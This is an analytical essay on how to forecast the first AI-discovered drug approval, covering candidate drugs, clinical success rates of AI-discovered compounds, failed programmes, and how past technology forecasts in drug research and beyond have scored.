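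### What would count as the first AI drug

BioSpace described zasocitinib as AI-designed in the headline *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. But Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research and development, told the trade magazine PharmaVoice in September 2026 that he would not use the phrase "first AI-approved drug" for a molecule that Nimbus had found in 2020, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

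Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a combination of physics-based simulation and machine learning. The simulation uses the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind to its target, and doesn't need to learn from examples. AI didn't find the target, TYK2, which the industry already knew about. The FDA approved Sotyktu, another drug that targets TYK2, in 2022. Machine learning contributed to the project, but nobody can say how much, because Nimbus did not run the same project without it.

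The choice of definition changes the forecast by years. Zasocitinib will have taken about 15 months to get from its first Phase 3 results, in December 2025, to an FDA decision. If the other two candidates succeed and take equally long, the dates are roughly these:

| What the definition requires | Leading candidate | Approval, if trials succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning helped select the molecule | Zasocitinib | March 2027 |
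| AI designed or optimised the molecule | GB-0895 | First half of 2030 |
| AI found both the target and the molecule | Rentosertib | 2030 or early 2031, probably in China first |

Two forecasters who agree about the outcome of every trial could therefore give dates for the "first AI drug" that are almost four years apart. If the question also requires FDA approval, rentosertib's date is even harder to estimate, because Insilico is running its Phase 3 trial only in China and the FDA might ask for evidence from other populations.

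A vague definition also makes a probability hard to interpret. About 92% of applications to regulators succeed, so a forecaster might give zasocitinib a 92% chance of approval. If there is an even chance that whoever settles the question will accept the drug as AI-discovered, the chance of a "yes" falls to 0.92 × 0.5, or 46%, even though the drug's chance of approval hasn't changed.

### Candidates that failed

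Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced in January 2020 that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was entering Phase 1 in Japan. Journalists described it as the first AI-designed drug to reach human trials. The exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. Two years later Sumitomo disclosed that it had abandoned the drug.

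It is unclear why DSP-1181 was discontinued. IntuitionLabs cites a report that it failed to meet the trial's criteria. A review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, says it had a favourable safety profile and notes that companies often stop a drug because of competition or a change of strategy. These accounts don't establish whether the molecule, the target or the business case was at fault. The project showed that saving more than three years of research doesn't guarantee a useful drug.

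The failure of BEN-2293 is easier to interpret. BenevolentAI's skin treatment missed its efficacy goals in a Phase 2a trial in April 2023, and the company cut up to 180 jobs. Schrödinger, a company known for physics-based simulation software, stopped developing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in Phase 1. If zasocitinib counts as an AI success because of how Nimbus combined simulation with machine learning, SGR-2921 should probably count as an AI failure. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' VRG50635, a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, did not get beyond an early trial (NCT06215755).

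Recursion's REC-994 is harder to classify. The company dropped it in May 2025, along with two other programmes, despite a positive signal in Phase 2. Recursion had merged with Exscientia six months earlier and was cutting back the combined pipeline. It kept REC-4881, which has since reduced the number or size of intestinal polyps in patients with an inherited disease by a median of 43% after 13 weeks.

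### Success rates so far

Individual cases are poor evidence about a whole class of drugs, since people remember the most dramatic ones. The most cited attempt at a full count, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), examined the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, meaning companies built around AI from the start, and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* explains that the count used a broad definition, which included molecules and vaccines that AI had discovered, drugs aimed at AI-discovered targets, and existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use.

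By the end of 2023, 24 of the compounds had completed Phase 1, and 21 of those were successful. That is 87.5%, but 24 is a small number. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. The simplest formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, puts the upper end just above 100%, which is impossible. The Wilson formula avoids this problem:

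(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of compounds and z is 1.96. With p = 0.875 and n = 24, the interval runs from 69% to 96%. In Phase 2, where only ten compounds had results and four succeeded, it is much wider:

| Phase | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval | Industry rate, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69% to 96% | 47% |
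| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% | 28% |

The Phase 1 result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because even the lower end of the interval is well above the industry rate. The Phase 2 result, however, is compatible with AI-discovered drugs succeeding considerably less often than average or more than twice as often.

If the observed rates are right, and Phase 3 and regulatory review go as they do for other drugs, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs entering Phase 1 will win approval. The lower ends of both intervals give 6%, slightly below the industry's rate of 6.7%, and the upper ends give 33%. Both rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so this range is wider than a true 95% interval. Still, a forecaster using only these data could not rule out either no improvement or a very large one.

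The IQVIA Institute made a newer comparison, checking that each programme really used AI and comparing small companies with other small companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase 1, substantially more than their peers, according to Roland. In Phase 2 they did about as well as their peers, and too few had finished Phase 3 to analyse. The sample is still relatively small, but the result is similar to that of Jayatunga and colleagues, and the comparison is fairer.

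Larger counts also exist, but they are less informative about success. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), identified 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2, according to IntuitionLabs. A drug can complete a phase without passing it, so the share that completed Phase 1 (60 of 117) measures progress rather than success.

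The companies in the ASCO count took a median of 6.5 years from founding to their first Phase 1 trial. At that pace, a company founded in 2027 would reach Phase 1 in about 2033. The median excludes companies that never reached Phase 1, so it is probably optimistic for a new company.

Another tracker, Medspark, counts over 173 AI-designed programmes in trials in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. Jayatunga and colleagues, however, found 67 compounds still in trials in 2023. Growth since then is therefore about sevenfold from Medspark's starting figure but less than threefold from Jayatunga's. Because counts for even the recent past differ this much, extrapolating the number of AI-discovered drugs to 2031 would be unwise.

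### Why passing Phase 1 says little about efficacy

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational cancer research, attributes the pattern in the 2024 data to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe, reaches the bloodstream in the right amount and leaves the body on schedule. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. A molecule can therefore pass Phase 1 without doing anything for the disease.

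A high Phase 1 success rate is still valuable. If 87.5% of candidates passed Phase 1 and the later success rates stayed at the industry average, 12.4 of every hundred would win approval instead of 6.7. But this assumes that the extra candidates reaching Phase 2 are as good as the others. Many companies now drop weak drugs during Phase 1, but start-ups with only one or two drugs, and investors waiting for good news, have a strong reason to keep testing theirs. Their Phase 1 success rate would then be high because they were less selective, and more of their drugs would fail in Phase 2.

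The IQVIA comparison provides some evidence against this explanation. Roland points out that if AI were only getting weak drugs through Phase 1, AI-discovered drugs should succeed less often in Phase 2 than the drugs of other small companies, and they don't. More drugs would make the comparison more persuasive, but for now it supports the view that AI helps companies make molecules with better drug-like properties.

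### Which drugs get counted

The high Phase 1 success rate may also be partly due to familiar targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' argument that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The largest group in the IQVIA set is also molecules that AI designed, typically against known targets. If other companies' drugs more often have new targets, a comparison with the industry average credits AI with an advantage that comes from choosing easier projects. A fair test would match each AI-discovered drug with a conventional one for the same disease and a similarly well-understood target.

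Counts of this kind also depend on what companies disclose. BCG's *AI Drug Discovery*, an earlier study of 24 AI-native companies, found detailed target information for only about a quarter of the programmes and allowed for the possibility that the companies over-reported their projects. Companies have an incentive to announce successes, and they can often remove failures from their websites unnoticed. Adding three missed failures to the 2024 analysis would lower its Phase 1 success rate from 88% to 78%, and adding six would lower it to 70%. The 95% interval doesn't cover this kind of error, because the formula treats the 24 compounds as a random sample.

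The success rate also depends on how candidates dropped for business reasons are counted. If two of the six unsuccessful Phase 2 drugs had worked but their owners had run out of money, leaving them out would raise the rate from 40% to 50%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 60%. Counting them as failures makes sense for forecasting approvals, since patients won't receive them, but not for judging whether AI finds better drugs.

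### Using the record in a forecast

The record is most useful for forecasts about particular drugs over the next five years. A forecaster can give a high probability that zasocitinib will be approved in 2027. For GB-0895, the probability of eventual approval is about 50%, the industry average for a drug entering Phase 3. That estimate may be slightly too high, because respiratory drugs have a lower overall success rate than most. Rentosertib is also a respiratory drug, and an average rate is even less certain to apply to it because its target is new.

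These three results will not settle whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often. If AI raises the Phase 2 success rate from 28% to 42%, as in the pipeline model, researchers would need about 86 completed Phase 2 programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The ASCO count includes eight completed programmes. If three quarters of its 117 drugs pass Phase 1, about 88 will enter Phase 2, and nearly all of them would have to finish to reach 86. New candidates will add to the total, but their trials will take years.

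Even the start of a trial can be hard to predict. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Alphabet built on DeepMind's AlphaFold work, has far more money than most start-ups. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first expected clinical trials by the end of 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026. By the middle of 2026, the company had not given a drug to a patient or named a clinical candidate.

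The record also covers drugs made with old technology. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and every compound with a Phase 1 result in the 2024 analysis had left the laboratory by 2023. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so a poor Phase 2 record for the older drugs would be only weak evidence against molecules designed with the tools of late 2026. At the present pace, there will not be many Phase 2 results for those newer molecules until the 2030s.

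## Past predictions about computers in drug research

Researchers will have to wait years for those results, but the dates of several older forecasts about computers in drug research have passed. Researchers can compare those forecasts with what happened.

### Designing drugs by computer, 1981 to 2000

In October 1981 the business magazine Fortune ran the cover line "Next Industrial Revolution: Designing Drugs by Computer at Merck". Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Review on Developing Small Molecule Kinase Inhibitors*, treat that cover as the formal start of computer-aided drug design. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, who knew the story from older colleagues, wrote in Scientific American's *The golden age of computational materials science?* (2013) that he could never find the article online. As he understood the prediction, once computers were fast enough, researchers would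 tell one how a drug behaves in the body and it would produce the answer. The cover line gave no date or number, so nobody can say when it should have come true.

Two months earlier, the science magazine Discover had made a more specific claim, which the investor Bruce Booth quotes in LifeSciVC's *Four Decades Of Hacking Biotech And Yet Biology Still Consumes Everything* (2017). The magazine said drug companies were screening about 8,000 compounds for each one that reached the market. A computer could show which compounds had little chance of working, so chemists would no longer spend weeks or months making them. This could save "millions of dollars and thousands of man-hours."

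Booth considers this promise broken because drug research became less productive over the following decades. Read literally, though, the promise was modest, since millions of dollars is a tiny share of what the industry spends. The odds of one in 8,000 are not a good test either, because a company that tests more compounds per drug has worse odds even if it spends less to find each drug. *Rational drug design, medicinal chemistry, planned serendipity and the impact of automation* (O'Connor, 1993) reports that by 1992 the industry usually gave the odds as one in 10,000, and that an Eli Lilly vice-president thought one in 50,000 was closer. But laboratories had automated their screening by then and could test 5 to 50 times as many samples as a decade before.

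Merck eventually sold a medicine of the kind Fortune described. Its HIV drug indinavir reached patients in 1996, and Booth lists it with two others from 1995–96 as early successes of computer-aided design. According to *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a 2026 review, design based on the target's structure decisively guided the development of this class of drugs, while in other projects computers mainly supported the chemists' own reasoning. A prediction in 1981 that computers would help design an important medicine would therefore have come true after about fifteen years. Li and colleagues attribute 25 of the 79 kinase inhibitors, a large class of drugs, approved by July 2023 to computer-aided design. That number depends on how much the computer must contribute for a drug to count, as it does with the label "AI-discovered".

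Some people inside drug companies were sceptical from early on. In Chemistry World's *With enough understanding and computing power, it should be possible*, a chemist remembers a new room marked CADD, for Computer-Assisted Drug Discovery. The older chemists across the hall had put up their own sign, BADD, for Brain-Assisted Drug Discovery.

Around 1990 the fashionable term was "rational drug design", which meant working out the structure of a target and designing a molecule to fit it. Forbes predicted in April 1991 that by the end of the decade this approach "may account for half the research dollars spent" at large drug companies. O'Connor, who worked at Bristol-Myers Squibb, tried to find out how much they were already spending on it. No large company he knew of published the figure, so he asked colleagues at several of them, as well as suppliers of modelling hardware and software. He estimated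 the share at 5% to 10% of drug discovery budgets in 1991, and called his method "admittedly hit-and-miss".

He also estimated that spending on rational design had grown by just over 20% a year since 1984, while the industry's research budget grew by about 15%. If both trends had continued, the share would have increased over the nine years to 2000 by a factor of

(1.20 / 1.15)⁹ ≈ 1.47

which turns 5–10% into roughly 7–15%. Even from 10%, the share would not reach a half until about 2029. Forbes therefore needed growth to speed up sharply, and O'Connor saw signs that it had slowed.

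O'Connor explained why with the example of endothelin, a substance that raises blood pressure. Researchers reported its discovery in 1988, and several companies wanted a drug to block it. Those using rational design needed the structure of its receptor, but they did not clone the receptor until 1992 and still had no crystal from which to determine its structure. Companies that screened everything they had were faster, and one published a blocker in May 1991. The example was convenient for O'Connor, who was speaking at a conference on laboratory automation, and the first HIV drugs from rational design came only three years after his paper.

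### IBM's forecast for 2010

In 2004 IBM's consulting arm published *Pharma 2010: Silicon Reality*, which named seven technologies it expected to transform the industry. Taylor's *IT at heart of future drug industry, claims IBM* reported that IBM predicted they would help cut the cost of developing a drug from an average of $802 million to as little as $200 million, and the time from 12–14 years to 3–5. IBM also expected them to "dramatically increase success rates" in human trials, according to PharmaVOICE's *Technology Will Revolutionize Pharma by 2010*.

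IBM expected that by 2006 a new generation of supercomputers, including its own Blue Gene, would perform a thousand trillion calculations a second and simulate large biological molecules. It expected that models of whole biological systems would then predict whether a drug was safe and effective, replacing many laboratory experiments, and that wearable sensors would collect data from patients outside the clinic. Some of the seven technologies, such as radio tags for tracking goods and continuous monitoring of factory processes, had little to do with the length of trials.

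A companion brief in IBM's *Pharma 2010* series gives the normal development time as 10 to 12 years, two years less than in the press coverage, but has the same target of "as little as 3-5 years". IBM probably chose the target first. If it had calculated the target by subtracting each technology's savings from the current development time, a different starting point should have given a different result.

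The deadline was also very close. To launch a drug in 2010 after three to five years of work, a company would have had to start between 2005 and 2007, so it would have needed the new tools, and regulators' agreement to rely on them, almost at once. Taylor describes the changes as happening over the next decade, which allows a little more time.

IBM built the first supercomputer to reach the promised speed in 2008, only two years late. But success rates in trials fell and costs rose, the opposite of what was forecast. Deloitte estimated that the largest companies spent $1.19 billion per drug in 2010, about six times IBM's figure. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, whose research supplied the $802 million baseline, put the cost at $2.6 billion in 2014, which *Computational methods in drug discovery* describes as an increase of nearly 150% in a decade. In 2018, *Computational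 Methodologies in the Exploration of Marine Natural Product Leads* reported that development from concept to market still took 13 to 15 years.

Lee Jones, who had run the global computer systems of a top-ten drug company for six years, warned in PharmaVOICE's *A Technology Revolution* that IBM's projections were an overestimation. Jones argued that companies avoided new technology because regulators might not accept the data it produced, and that each company wanted its own specialised software at the lowest price. Jones thought it naive to expect major technological change in the industry by 2010.

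Jones's best evidence was combinatorial chemistry, which sped up early research by making large numbers of compounds at once. Companies had recently spent heavily on computing for it, but the number of products entering Phase 3 had not yet increased. This provides a base rate for how often faster early research leads to more late-stage drugs, though from only one case. Jones said much less about the difficulty of predicting human biology, which Booth and others now consider the main obstacle.

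### PwC's forecast for 2020

Four years after IBM, the consultancy PwC made a similar forecast with a longer horizon. According to the summary of PwC's *Pharma 2020*, research and development "may be shortened by two-thirds" by 2020, while success rates "may dramatically increase" and trials could become much cheaper. PwC also predicted that new computing would lead to "virtual man", a model of the whole human body on which researchers could test a drug before giving it to anyone.

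The full report, *Virtual R&D*, is more cautious about virtual man than the summary is. PwC thought it "probably unrealistic" to expect virtual patients within twelve years, because many processes in the body were poorly understood and building the model would take far more work than the Human Genome Project. It expected only virtual cells, organs and animals to be in wide use by 2020, so the two-thirds saving would have to come from something other than virtual patients.

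PwC's charts showed the three trial phases and the regulator's review taking eight years altogether in 2008 and predicted that they would take three by 2020. One continuous trial in 20 to 100 patients, chosen for their genetic profile and exact type of disease, would replace the usual phases. Biomarkers (measurable signs that can stand in for a slow outcome such as survival) would shorten the wait for results. The regulator would then issue a "live licence" for a small group of patients and extend it as evidence accumulated. Better computing was supposed to make all this safe, but most of the reduction in time depended on regulators accepting evidence from a hundred people or fewer.

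PwC did give an example of simulation speeding up a trial. The software company Entelos simulated different doses of a new diabetes drug for Johnson & Johnson, which redesigned its Phase 1 trial as a result. The redesigned trial took 40% less time and needed 66% fewer patients. Phase 1 took a year and a half in PwC's chart, so the same time saving on every drug would have removed about seven months from the eight years.

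According to IQVIA, the median clinical development time was ten years by 2022. IQVIA's and PwC's figures may not measure exactly the same period, but nothing suggests that development time fell to three years. Success rates went down instead of up. PwC also expected one or two "supercentres" per country to run all the trials, whereas rentosertib's Phase 3 trial alone involves 47 centres in China.

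In 2020, companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under twelve months. They did it by overlapping the stages of development under emergency rules, and Pfizer's main trial still enrolled more than 40,000 people, so the vaccines only loosely fit what PwC said "may" happen.

Some of PwC's smaller predictions did better. It said that electronic medical records would be widespread by 2020, and in the United States they were. Others failed because PwC was wrong about what technology could already do. As an example of remote monitoring, it described a handheld Theranos device that supposedly detected adverse drug reactions from tiny blood samples. Theranos closed in 2018 after journalists and regulators found that its blood tests did not work as advertised.

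The IBM and PwC forecasts both relied on simulated biology, remote monitoring and collecting much of the evidence about a drug after an early launch, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### The 2023 CPHI survey

CPHI, which runs trade fairs for the drug industry, surveyed 250 companies in 2023 and published the results shortly before its fair in Barcelona. Murphy (2023), in *CPHI Annual Report Predicts AI Transformation of All Drug Development Processes*, reported these predictions:

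| Prediction | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approves the first drug fully discovered and developed by AI in under two years (20% of respondents) | September 2025 | Failed |
| The same within five years (62%) | September 2028 | Open |
| More than 52% of newly approved drugs are discovered or developed using AI | 2030 | Open |
| More than half of approved drugs involve AI in development or manufacturing | 2033 | Open |

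Four in five respondents did not share the failed prediction, and so far they have been right. If the 62% includes the 20%, as seems likely, then 42 of every 80 respondents who expected a longer wait (53%) still thought five years would be enough. These percentages don't measure how confident respondents were. Someone who thought approval within two years was barely more likely than not would count the same as someone who was certain.

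Whether the five-year prediction comes true depends on how "fully" is interpreted. The decision on zasocitinib is due well before the deadline, but AI did only part of the work on it. GB-0895 and rentosertib fit that description better but will probably come too late. The 62% will probably be wrong if "fully" has its normal meaning, and right if the judge is lenient. Bikash Chatterjee, an expert who contributed to CPHI's report, was more certain, saying that approval of an AI-discovered molecule would come "definitely within the next two to five years."

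The prediction for 2030 combines a nearly impossible claim with one that is very easy to meet. For the first to come true, AI would have to discover about 40 of the 70 to 80 new drugs expected that year. At the median pace, those drugs entered Phase 1 around 2020, and few AI-discovered drugs have even completed Phase 2. The second claim, "developed using AI", could include any drug whose maker used a language model to draft part of the application, which may be true of nearly all new drugs by 2030.

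The prediction in Murphy's headline, that AI would transform every drug development process by 2026, has the shortest deadline. With less than a month left, AI has changed parts of the work, especially the design of molecules, but it clearly hasn't transformed every process.

### Protein structure prediction

Computer prediction of protein shapes also improved faster than people expected. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the order of the amino acids largely determines that shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, and biologists had hoped for decades to calculate it from the amino acid order instead.

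Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has measured their progress every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or are about to, but have not published. Competing teams receive only the sequences and submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. The main score, known as GDT, runs from 0 to 100:

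GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the correct position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. The organisers consider a score of around 90 comparable to experimental accuracy.

From 2006 to 2016, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins stayed at around 40 or below. In 2018, DeepMind entered its first version of AlphaFold, which scored just under 60. In 2020, the second version scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 across all of them. A forecaster who extended the ten-year trend in 2016 would have expected a score in the low 40s for 2020. A forecaster who saw the 2018 result and expected another 20-point gain would have predicted just under 80, which was still too low.

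In a 2013 article written from inside the field, Jogalekar listed predicting a protein's fold among the problems that drug designers had faced since the 1980s, despite enormous improvements in hardware and software. His description was fair, but DeepMind largely solved the problem for single proteins seven years later. IBM had been far more optimistic, but it expected progress to come from supercomputers that simulated the physics of folding. DeepMind instead trained a neural network on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive over several decades. The network also compared related sequences from many species, because amino acids that change together in evolution often touch each other in the folded protein.

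The jump in CASP scores was hard to predict from earlier scores because they measured only results. The archive of structures, the sequence databases and machine learning in general were all improving while the scores barely rose. A forecaster who followed those inputs would have had some reason to expect a jump, but probably couldn't have said in which year.

AlphaFold did not shorten trials, because chemists use a protein's shape years earlier, when they design a molecule to bind to it. Even if the molecule binds, the protein can be the wrong target. LifeSciVC gives the example of p38, a protein involved in inflammation. Researchers published dozens of papers about successful computer-aided design against it, but Booth calls the clinical record "a veritable graveyard". Computational chemists had worked on another protein, ZAP70, since the mid-1990s without producing an approved drug by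 2017. A blocker of renin, which helps control blood pressure, won approval but had problems in a later Phase 3 trial.

It is also too early to see AlphaFold's effect on drug approvals. DeepMind released the program in 2021, and a typical project that began then would finish in about 2036. The lack of approved drugs that started from an AlphaFold structure therefore gives almost no evidence of how useful the structures are.

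### Why the forecasts went wrong

Most of these forecasts began with a real improvement in one part of the work. Computers ruled out bad compounds in the 1980s, simulation shortened a diabetes trial, and supercomputers reached the speed IBM promised. Forecasters then wrongly applied the gain to the whole pipeline. Francis Collins made a similar mistake when he expected cheap sequencing to change medical care quickly. Today's AI is far more capable than anything IBM had in 2004, so the failure of IBM's forecast is weak evidence about what current tools can do, but better evidence about how people reason from a new tool to new medicines.

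Booth also describes companies that test their software on an old project and show that it would have found the drug much faster than the chemists did. Often the company has fitted its model too closely to the known answer, and the software then fails on a new project. A forecaster who sees only the demonstration will overestimate how much the software improves even that one stage.

The wording makes it hard to say how wrong the forecasters were. IBM wrote "could", and Forbes and PwC wrote "may". If PwC meant that a two-thirds cut had a 20% chance, its Brier score is 0.04, which is good, but if it meant 80%, the score is 0.64. Readers probably took it to mean closer to 80%, because PwC was advising companies to reorganise their research around the forecast.

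Several forecasters also had something to sell. IBM, which made supercomputers, put them first on its list of seven technologies. PwC sells advice to drug companies, and CPHI sells places at trade fairs. This is a reason for caution, although the people who know a technology best often earn their living from it. Sceptics can have interests too. O'Connor's team, for example, ran the screening machines that competed with rational design. Booth's doubts are more persuasive because they went against some of his own interests. He co-founded Nimbus, which later found zasocitinib, with the head of the simulation company Schrödinger.

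These examples don't show how often such forecasts fail, because they are famous partly for having failed. Booth chose the Discover passage because it sounded like the sales pitches he was hearing in 2017, and O'Connor introduced the Forbes prediction as "a particularly florid example" of hype. People rarely write essays about correct forecasts, such as a consultant's expectation that hospitals would adopt electronic records. Estimating a failure rate requires a large set of forecasts chosen without knowledge of how they turned out.

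## How old technology forecasts scored

People have compiled such sets for technology in general by taking every checkable forecast from a book or a group of documents and looking up what had happened.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, counted how many had arrived.

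*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A rating of 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and 3 meant that it might still happen. About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning their average rating was 2 or lower. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

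Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were correct in computers and communication, and half or fewer in every other field, including health and biotechnology. He thought computing did better because its capabilities were already rising and its costs falling steadily in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener could extend a visible trend. This is plausible, but he came up with the explanation after seeing the results, which came from a single list of forecasts.

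The share of forecasts judged correct depends almost as much on how strictly they are graded as on the field they cover. The futurist Andy Hines graded the same hundred forecasts himself and found that 49% had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% were close, so a grader who counted the close ones could report 74%.

Kahn and Wiener did not attach a probability to each forecast, but Muehlhauser worked out roughly what they believed. They added a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so they must have given the first hundred more than 83%. If they gave each one 90%, their average Brier score was

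0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² ≈ 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a more generous reading, in which they meant something like 65% to 90%. Even at 65% the score is 0.29. Kahn and Wiener knew a great deal about which technologies were possible, but were far too confident that they would arrive on time.

### Whether something happens, and when

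The Kahn and Wiener list gave every forecast the same deadline, so it shows little about how accuracy changes with the horizon. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes, such as the type of technology and where the forecast was published, affected accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect.

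They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. The share of successes, as Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report it, was 38% to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. For a forecast made in December 2026, the rule works out like this:

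| Predicted date | Event must happen between | Past success rate at similar horizons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2031 | Mid-2030 and mid-2033 | 38–39% |
| December 2036 | Late 2033 and late 2039 | 38–39% |
| December 2041 | Mid-2037 and mid-2046 | 14% |

Five-year and ten-year forecasts succeeded at about the same rate, but the ten-year forecasts were half as precise because the window for a correct forecast was twice as wide. Most fifteen-year forecasts missed their window, even though it was nine years wide. Some predicted events came too early or too late, and others had not happened.

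Fye and colleagues found that methods relying on experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This makes sense for medicines, because a chemist may know that a kind of molecule can work, but the approval date also depends on funding, enrolment and the length of trials, for which there are data from drugs in development.

The study also found that forecasters overestimated the time to an event as often as they underestimated it. This is compatible with the common view that technology forecasts are too optimistic, because an error in years can be measured only for events that have happened. Suppose that, of 100 forecasts whose deadlines have passed, 30 events came early, 30 came late and 40 have not happened. The measurable errors are evenly balanced, yet 70 of the 100 forecasts were too optimistic. The finding is therefore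 weak evidence that forecasts of the first AI-discovered drug are as likely to be too late as too early.

The first project behind this work checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In 2012 an extension for the US Department of Defense extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Short-term forecasts again did better than longer ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

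Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years. Unlike in the earlier study, longer horizons did not reduce accuracy. Both results can be right because the rule allows larger errors at longer horizons, and because many of the forecasts in the later study concerned population, energy or natural resources. Population twenty years ahead is easier to forecast than technology that may not exist yet, because a country's future population depends largely on people who are already alive.

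### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti got a much more encouraging result. They took 81 forecasts about warfare in 2020 from five publications from the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average score was 0.76 for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead.

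Most of the difference from 14% is due to the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if anyone in the world had tested and qualified the system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally by 2020. A 1996 forecast of a sensor that appeared in 2005 therefore counted as correct. It would have failed under the 30% rule, which required the sensor to appear between about 2013 and 2027. The military study also did not require the technology to be widely used. In drug discovery, a tool would meet a comparable standard once it worked, long before any patient benefited from it.

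As in Albright's study, forecasts about information did better. The 38 forecasts about sensing, communications, electronic warfare and command averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection. Among the latter, forecasts about weapons for hitting visible targets did worst, at 0.50. Part of that low score was unavoidable because the category's nine forecasts included two contradictory pairs. One source predicted that aircraft would carry laser weapons and another predicted that they would not, and there was a similar disagreement about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so the category could not have averaged more than about 0.78.

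Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that the forecasters failed to foresee, which they call perhaps a far more profound limitation than the difficulty of judging the forecasts. Under their scoring, a 2010 list of predictions about drug research would lose no marks for leaving out AlphaFold. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, did count omissions, and found that a panel whose forecasts mostly looked reasonable had missed three important innovations.

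### Objections to the scores

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts made ten or more years ahead, so Muehlhauser looked for a reliable record of them on its behalf. He found it hard to learn much from the existing studies, including those by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti. He also advised against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's study, which he had commissioned himself.

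Vague wording is one reason old forecasts are hard to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases will be available" by 2000. This could mean one vaccine against all these diseases, one vaccine against several of them, or separate vaccines that most people could get, and whether the forecast was right depends on which meaning was intended.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so researchers can't measure their calibration. Researchers can only count correct forecasts, and forecasters who chose easy questions score better on that measure. Muehlhauser's example of an easy forecast is that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

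The studies seldom test a simple method on the same questions, which would show how hard the questions were. Mullins does report that every forecasting method beat an "uninformed guess", and the earlier studies made similar comparisons, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by the way the studies modelled a guess. He also notes that hardly anyone planned to check the old forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

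Kott and Perconti had to turn old prose into statements that judges could score, and they removed the qualifications. If an author had written that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough research, the judges saw a statement that it would be. This makes a cautious author look more confident and more wrong. Judges also know how things turned out, so they may read an old, loose phrase as a description of something that exists today, which makes the author look better.

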